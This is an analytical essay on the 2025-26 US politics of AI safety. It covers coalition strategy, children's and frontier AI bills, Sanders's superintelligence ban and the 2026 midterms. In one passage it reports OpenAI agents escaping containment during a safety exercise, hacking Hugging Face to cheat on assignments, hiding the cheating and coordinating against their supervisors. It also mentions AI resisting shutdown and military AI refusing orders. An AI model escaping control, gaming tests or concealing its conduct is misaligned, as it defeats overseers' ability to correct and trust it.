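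John Sherman (not the congressman Brad Sherman), who runs the AI Risk Network, agrees. He spent decades in television and video production before an article by Yudkowsky alarmed him in 2023. Extinction is still his main concern, but he thinks campaigners must take "side roads" to get to the subject. He imagines a family in Ohio. The father dislikes the new AI policies at his office, someone is building a data centre behind the local school, a teenager spends hours on ChatGPT, and a daughter at college wants to drop out and work in construction. Sherman wants AI safety campaigners to embrace all of these concerns.

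The drawback of allies is that they bring votes for their own demands. If the developer moves the data centre to another county, the family's neighbours have won and can stop campaigning. Numbers help most when everyone wants to stop the same thing, as with the moratorium, and Leicht doubts that anyone could easily turn that alliance to another purpose. McCoy answers that Congress will legislate on AI sooner or later, and that the organised groups which take part will shape the result. Transformer adds that extinction already ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in a 2025 Seismic poll, so it may need other causes to get any attention. That seems right, and it limits what campaigners can lose by joining a coalition, though it is weaker evidence of what they would gain.

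Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025, argues that a popular movement would leave its founders worse off:

1. Arguments about loss of control are too complicated to hold a mass movement together, so organisers would have to recruit through jobs, inequality, the environment and dislike of technology companies.
2. A movement's members commit themselves to simple, lasting demands, but the most useful demands about frontier AI change as the technology changes.
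3. Nobody can see the risk of extinction fall, so leaders would have no agreed measure with which to justify a change of course.
4. The movement would therefore drift towards its members' other causes or go on demanding outdated policies.

He points out that a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a legal threshold of 10^25 operations, would already have been unworkable when he wrote. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because they could count deaths, but AI safety has no comparable measure. If a company stops releasing its best models and uses them only internally, this may look like a victory and make the public feel safer while the danger grows.

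Leicht's historical example is Brexit. The campaign to leave the European Union united very different people behind one policy, and he thinks the UK Independence Party's poor results after the referendum show that nobody could redirect them. Later events weaken this argument. By 2025 the party's former leader, Nigel Farage, was leading British opinion polls with a new party, Reform UK, and a much wider set of demands. Movements can evidently change what they ask for, but Leicht may well be right to doubt that they will change it in the direction experts would advise.

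He also thinks a movement would reduce the credibility AI safety already has. The revolt against the moratorium impressed senators because they believed it was genuine. If safety groups had been seen organising the populist right beforehand, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed the revolt as astroturf, a paid campaign posing as a popular one. Experts would lose credibility too, because the public and politicians would judge them by the movement's wildest members.

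The Center for AI Safety, for example, hired Sherman to direct its public engagement and parted with him little more than two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down. In April 2026, after someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, police arrested a man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer reached the opposite conclusion to Leicht, suggesting that a broad movement would give frightened people something lawful to do.

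Leicht accepts some alliances. He wants narrow organisations that speak for a particular group, such as artists or workers, and his model is Encode AI, which combined its standing as a youth group with a campaign for laws against sexual images of children. In a 2026 article, The Dossier accused Encode and other groups of running a fake popular campaign in Utah, and it said much the same of McCoy's Humans First. Opponents apparently make the accusation whether a group is narrow or broad, which weakens Leicht's reason for preferring narrow ones. By July 2026 he was recommending many separate safety organisations with different messages, so that politicians of every kind could explain a frontier bill to their own voters. This would still join the causes in a sense, but each group would make its own case without having to agree on a common list of grievances.

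A coalition can also hold together because its members use one word for different goals. Some people in AI safety call this a conflationary alliance. Each member takes a word such as "safety" to mean its own goal, so the disagreement stays hidden until legislators have to define the word in law. Legislators are likely to choose the definition that causes them the least trouble, and some members will then have helped to pass a law they did not want.

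Fiefia himself used "catastrophic risks" for the dangers that chatbots may pose to children, according to the law firm Mintz (2026). But his bill defined the term as a danger of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and had a separate term for risks to children. A careful definition keeps this confusion out of a law but not out of the coalition, whose members may not notice which definition a committee removes.

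Environmental campaigners faced a similar problem and largely overcame it. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, said in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that very different climate groups can work together because they all want to slow and reverse global heating. She was unsure whether people worried about AI could agree on one such goal. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, feared that passionate allies with a poor grasp of the subject would overwhelm the rest, and cited quarrels over data centres' water use as an example. As a precaution, PauseAI's American branch welcomes people with any worry about AI provided they agree with its proposed solutions.

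How much this matters depends on which law one thinks is necessary. If transparency reports and tests before release would be enough, a senator could vote for them out of concern for teenagers, and it would matter little whether the senator had ever thought about superintelligence. Some people who fear extinction think only far more drastic measures would work, such as an agreement with China to stop frontier AI development or strict limits on who may own advanced chips. They doubt that any politician would accept the drawbacks of such measures without understanding the danger. They also find that when they try to describe a system that could outmanoeuvre governments, listeners keep picturing a better chatbot, and that talking about today's chatbots makes this worse.

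## What the combined coalition won, blocked and lost

If concern for children and jobs leads politicians to take up catastrophic risk, bills on frontier AI should have begun to advance in 2026, well after the children's bills. If combining the issues weakens the push on catastrophic risk, the children's bills should have advanced alone or been traded for something the industry wanted. Events in 2026 are only a rough test of these two views. Children's bills are easier to pass whatever campaigners do, so their progress would not prove that combining the issues did harm. That summer the public also learned that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped from a company's tests, which gave Congress a reason unrelated to any coalition to fear losing control of AI.

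### The children's bills

The Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act, Hawley's bill to keep companion chatbots away from minors, on 30 April, but it still needed a vote of the full Senate. Ted Cruz, who had fought for the moratorium on state AI laws, led a milder rival, the CHATBOT Act, with Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat. According to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts*, the CHATBOT Act would require companies to build "family accounts" that let parents control how their children use chatbots. Accounts for children under 13 would need a parent's consent and start with the safest settings. AI companies had seen the text, and committee staff hoped the bill would survive the free speech challenges that had defeated many state laws.

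Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Mullin (2026) opposed the CHATBOT Act in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*. In June the Act's two cosponsors, John Curtis of Utah and Adam Schiff of California, introduced their own chatbot bill, the SAFE KIDS Act (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026).

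Wider bills on children's online safety got further. On 29 June the House passed a package of them, the KIDS Act, by an overwhelming margin, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). On 5 August a Senate committee voted unanimously for a different version of the Kids Online Safety Act. Hagen (2026), in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, says the two chambers would have to reconcile their versions. The committee approved four proposals that day, including this one, and chatbots were among their targets. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless".

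By November child-safety advocates were turning to the annual defence act. Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that Hawley and Dick Durbin had got one of their bills into a set of amendments to the Senate's version. The bill would make it easier for victims of child sexual exploitation to sue platforms that promoted or facilitated the abuse. Another bill, which would let people sue over intimate images made with AI, had passed the Senate in January, but the House had not taken it up.

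The children's bills advanced by themselves, as the dilution argument predicts. But they probably would have done so even if people worried about extinction had never joined a coalition with parents. They also ran into trouble because the House and Senate, and even senators on the same side, disagreed about how strict the bills should be.

*White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June the White House was negotiating to block state AI laws in exchange for the Kids Online Safety Act, federal age verification, and the NO FAKES Act, which deals with AI copies of people's voices and likenesses. The offer was aimed at parents and artists, the same two groups that Cruz had tried to satisfy in his short-lived deal with Marsha Blackburn a year earlier. By the autumn, Congress had still not blocked the state laws.

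### The Great American AI Act

In 2025 the supporters of preemption offered nothing to people worried about superintelligence. That changed in June 2026, when Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a nearly 300-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Leicht, who liked the draft, Congress would adopt a national version of the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI, make it easier to enforce, and strengthen and fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In return, the industry would get preemption of many state laws on AI development.

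This was worth considering for someone who cares only about catastrophic risk, because a federal law would apply everywhere, including in Utah, where HB 286 had failed a few months earlier. The main drawback was that states could no longer pass stricter laws if models became more dangerous and Congress failed to keep up.

Prominent safety groups rejected the draft. According to Leicht, they would not accept preemption and took its inclusion as proof that the industry had captured the process. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan. They did not mention the frontier rules but attacked preemption, linking it to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings, and one ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children.

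This made some sense as campaigning, since messages about children had done well in the October 2025 test and extinction had come last. But a voter who saw the advertisements would have learned nothing about frontier AI, and would probably have thought Trahan was a friend of the industry, although she had just helped write rules for its most powerful models. The campaign is a strong example for people who fear that a joint message will crowd out catastrophic risk, and a safety group was responsible for it.

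Leicht thinks the groups' alliance with child-safety groups, unions and populists forced them to reject the draft, because those allies would never have traded state laws for narrow rules on frontier AI. The rejection may have scared off cosponsors, though Leicht doesn't claim to know how many. He worries more that politicians who care about frontier safety but disagree with the coalition about privacy or copyright may decide that proposing a compromise will only get them a hostile advertisement. He concedes that the draft almost certainly would never have passed.

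Leicht also sets out the case for refusing. The groups believed the industry would have to offer more later, because voters were starting to care more about AI and states kept passing laws. Defenders of the strategy add that Democrats will drive technology regulation, and that no Democrat can win against the unions, child-safety groups and public opinion as well as the industry. These are reasons to turn down this particular offer, but neither they nor Leicht's evidence shows that the coalition couldn't accept a better one. An offer of strong frontier rules that left state laws on children and work alone would test his charge more fairly.

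By mid-September, waiting seemed to have been a good strategy. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators had a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft would still have overridden state AI laws, but the power to block models is a much bigger concession in return than the Trahan–Obernolte draft seems to have offered. The summer's incidents probably did more than the advertisements to bring about that concession, however. Waiting is also riskier for some members of the coalition than for others, because a union can seek a better deal in five years, while some people who fear extinction doubt that there will be time.

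Meanwhile the states kept passing AI laws, which is the coalition's best claim to a win. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists the AI bills that Governor Newsom of California signed that month. Two set up state systems for certifying independent evaluators of AI and registering auditors. Another, known as Adam's Law, requires companies that run companion chatbots to keep crisis protocols and undergo outside child-safety audits. Supporters of AB 1064 had failed to win an audit requirement the year before. A fourth bars employers from letting AI alone decide whether to discipline or fire workers.

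Within a month, one state had enacted laws that addressed some of the concerns of parents, workers and people worried about frontier models. Congress had done nothing comparable. The ten-year moratorium would probably have made most of these laws unenforceable, so the groups that together defeated it can take some credit for them.

### How Sanders came to propose a ban

Bernie Sanders's proposals look more like a stepping stone than anything else that happened in Congress. In October 2025 his staff's report on 97 million lost jobs left out the worry about losing control of AI. By 25 March 2026, when he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the US Senate, he was combining both concerns. The bill would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act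 Section by Section* (2026) summarises the bill's findings, which quote Elon Musk saying both that AI and robots will replace all jobs and that AI is like "summoning the demon", and Dario Amodei on the loss of half of all entry-level white-collar jobs.

On 3 September Sanders and Greg Casar, the chair of the House progressives, announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Jobs were no longer part of their argument. In Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, they write about AI that escapes human control, new viruses made with AI's help, and safety promises that companies had broken. They still want to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans cannot control, and Sanders says that a handful of them must not decide the future of humanity.

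The populism is confined to the argument for the bill. None of it appears in the provisions that Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, summarise:

- nobody may develop or deploy artificial superintelligence;
- developers of advanced AI must pause until a new federal regulator has written safety rules and a process for reviewing models;
- the regulator, a cabinet-level agency, would monitor frontier systems throughout their lives, supervise the removal of abilities such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence;
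- individuals who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty";
- the United States would seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence anywhere.

The bill would count a system as superintelligence if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. It would also count a system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Because matching human performance is enough, the ban would start well below the level its name suggests, and a strict regulator might apply it to some models already on sale. Matching human performance is also enough under S. 2938, Hawley and Blumenthal's bill on testing, but that bill would only require tests and plans, while this one would impose prison sentences.

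Sanders and Casar named no other sponsors in their announcement. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill when Sanders and Casar released it on 23 September. One was Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. The week before the release, Sanders had appeared at a conference on AI alongside Republicans such as Steve Bannon, who shares his dislike of data centres.

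The order of these documents fits the stepping-stone argument well, since Sanders began with jobs, moved to jobs and catastrophe together, and ended with a bill on loss of control. Casar's part in it also supports the argument, because he had mainly wanted laws to limit corporate power. But Sanders had already said in the summer of 2025 that experts feared losing control of AI, so he may have changed what he emphasised more than what he believed. The danger had also become much easier to point to between the data centre bill and the ban.

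### New models and escaped agents

A House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on AI on 16 April, shortly after Anthropic announced its Mythos model. The company was limiting access to the model because it appeared able to hack into major institutions. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes the members' varied worries. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, feared that federal workers were giving sensitive data to chatbots. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked about pornographic images of real people, and John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, asked about military AI that might refuse on moral grounds to let soldiers kill. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, raised energy and the climate. Dave Min, a California Democrat, thought that without a proper response to AI "we're going to have a revolution on our hands".

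Then Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of the think tank ITIF, answered that he didn't think AI would kill us, but he wanted the government to fund serious safety research. At Nancy Mace's hearing seven months earlier, Crane had talked about coal miners who had been told to learn to code. Eric Burlison, who had read out I. J. Good's passage on the last invention at that earlier hearing, now compared one company's automated factories to *Star Trek* and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

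Crane's question is hard to credit to the campaign for children, because many members at the roundtable talked about Mythos, which is the more obvious prompt. One question also doesn't show what Crane believed, just as Burlison's curiosity in 2025 didn't show what Burlison believed.

News broke in July that more than a thousand OpenAI agents had escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were going against their supervisors' wishes. Sanders's office says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Other companies then reported similar incidents.

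On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced he was resigning from Anthropic and accused the companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that a colleague, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Four days later Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman agreed.

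The table sets these events beside what members did.

| Event outside Congress | What members did afterwards |
|---|---|
| None of the year's major incidents yet | 25 March: Sanders introduces the data centre bill, with warnings of catastrophe in its findings |
| Early April: Anthropic limits access to Mythos | 16 April: Crane asks about "our own destruction". June: Trahan and Obernolte publish their draft |
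| July: the public learns of the OpenAI agents' escape | 3 September: Sanders and Casar announce the ban. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduce a bill on voluntary standards for AI agents |
| 8 to 12 September: Coxon resigns; Amodei and Altman back a slowdown | Mid-September: Hawley and Blumenthal ask for a vote on S. 2938. John Kennedy tries to pass a "kill switch" bill |

Sanders and Casar announced the ban on superintelligence five days before Coxon resigned, so the resignation can't have caused it. The escaped agents can't explain S. 2938, which dates from 2025, or the warnings in Sanders's March bill, because both came before the escapes. But the escapes do seem to explain much of the urgency that autumn. In a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), Hawley and Blumenthal told congressional leaders that swarms of rogue agents had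 "removed lingering doubts" about the harm such systems could do to computer networks. Sanders and Casar cited the incidents at length. Neither pair gave a teenager's death as the reason to act on frontier AI.

The list of 21 members who took AGI seriously gives a rough idea of how far concern had spread. It included Hawley, Blumenthal and Sanders, as well as Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, who were promoting a bill to require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems. It did not include Casar, Kennedy, Trahan, Obernolte, Gottheimer or Lawler, or Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar, who were negotiating the main Senate bill on AI safety. The list was unreliable, and some of these members may have been worried for years. But Cruz had told the Senate in 2025 that China would be pleased if states kept regulating AI, and it is hard to imagine him negotiating such a bill then.

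The coalition may still deserve a smaller share of the credit. Solender writes that the warnings revived existing bipartisan proposals. Hawley, who wrote the most developed one, says parents convinced him that Congress had to regulate AI. The campaign for children may have helped produce willing sponsors, and the incidents may then have made their bills urgent. The timing alone doesn't establish this, since Hawley might have written S. 2938 anyway.

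### What became of the frontier bills

Urgency did not produce a law. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, Lau and colleagues report. Kennedy, himself a Louisiana Republican, had asked for unanimous consent to advance his AI Emergency Button Act (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). This procedure saves weeks of floor time, but a single senator can stop it by objecting. A Republican objection also stopped Mark Warner of Virginia, who promised to keep trying (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, 2026). Neither defeat shows how a majority would have voted.

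| Proposal | What it would do | Where it stood |
|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Compulsory federal testing of advanced AI | Sponsors were asking for a vote in September |
| Trahan–Obernolte | National frontier rules in exchange for preemption | Discussion draft in June; sponsors were promoting a comprehensive bill, the Frontier Act, in September |
| Cruz–Klobuchar talks | Federal rules on AI safety | No agreement by late September |
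| AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy) | A "kill switch" for AI | Blocked in the Senate in September |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (Gottheimer, Lawler) | Voluntary standards for AI agents | Introduced in September |
| Superintelligence ban (Sanders, Casar) | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI | Released in September |

The Senate talks were the best chance of a law that year. By 11 September, they had run into disagreements over how far to go (Gold 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). By the end of the month they had stalled, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found that Democrats generally wanted heavier regulation but that members were "all over the map" even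 within their own parties.

House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess, and Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Committee chairs' power over the agenda still mattered. Paul Williams of the Center for Public Enterprise complained that the Senate committee responsible for technology had scheduled no hearings on AI for the next four months and was prioritising a bill on college sports.

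The White House chose voluntary measures. On 29 September Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies signed an accord that promised internal controls and independent auditors. In October he set up a "Super Intelligence Force" to assess the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission also sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic that month, seeking documents on their recent security incidents as part of an investigation into possible consumer protection violations. This modestly supports those who want to make AI companies accountable in general, because an agency was using rules for ordinary products to ask about systems that had escaped control.

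Children's bills passed the House or the Senate in 2026, but no frontier bill passed either chamber. Still, it is hard to find a frontier bill that failed because children's bills had used up Congress's attention. Members and reporters described the obstacles as Republican leaders, the White House, and disagreement about how strict the rules should be. The exception is the Trahan–Obernolte draft, which the alliance damaged but which was likely to fail anyway.

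### The midterms

On 3 November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and they will have a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Lau, Frame and colleagues think voters seem to have given lawmakers a mandate to deal with AI, citing an NBC exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress. Hendrix (2026) cites the same figure in *US Midterms Results Present 'Real Moment for Change'*.

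That number is remarkably high for an issue that ranked behind most others in the polls of 2025, but a voter can call several things a major factor, so 56 percent doesn't mean that AI outranked the cost of living. The question also puts AI and data centres together, so someone angry about a new data centre nearby would give the same answer as someone afraid of superintelligence. Many people were angry about data centres. In a CBS exit poll that Hendrix describes, large majorities opposed having one built in their community, and those voters leaned towards Democrats.

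Marwick (2026), in *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI*, calls the election result a referendum on prices, tariffs, the war on Iran and Trump himself, among other things, but thinks the technology industry's power was high on voters' minds. Annie Andrews in South Carolina and Gina Hinojosa in Texas won surprising victories after promising a moratorium on data centres. Ballot measures to restrict data centres passed easily. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, called for a federal agency to regulate frontier models, a proposal closer to the concerns of people who fear catastrophe, though he also promised the public an "AI dividend".

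Marwick argues that data centres are the industry's weak point because they give people a visible place to oppose it. Several winners still campaigned on the populist grievances of 2025 after a year of rogue agents and warnings of extinction. This doesn't show that AI decided any particular race, since voters had many other reasons to turn against Trump's party.

The new majority has not decided what to do with its power. Lieu had privately urged Democratic leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI, and Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, declined in October to rule one out. But some incoming committee chairs have lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdiction. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader on 1 December over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint House-Senate committee. Schumer has not said whether he supports one.

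Concern about China can still prompt Congress to act, too. After a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia broke in late October, members of both parties pushed for stricter controls on chip exports in the year-end defence bill, which Hawley and Durbin hope will also include their measure on child exploitation. Any bill on frontier AI that has not passed by early January will expire with the 119th Congress. Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Senate where the 56 Democrats need at least four Republican votes to end debate, and Trump can veto any bill that passes.
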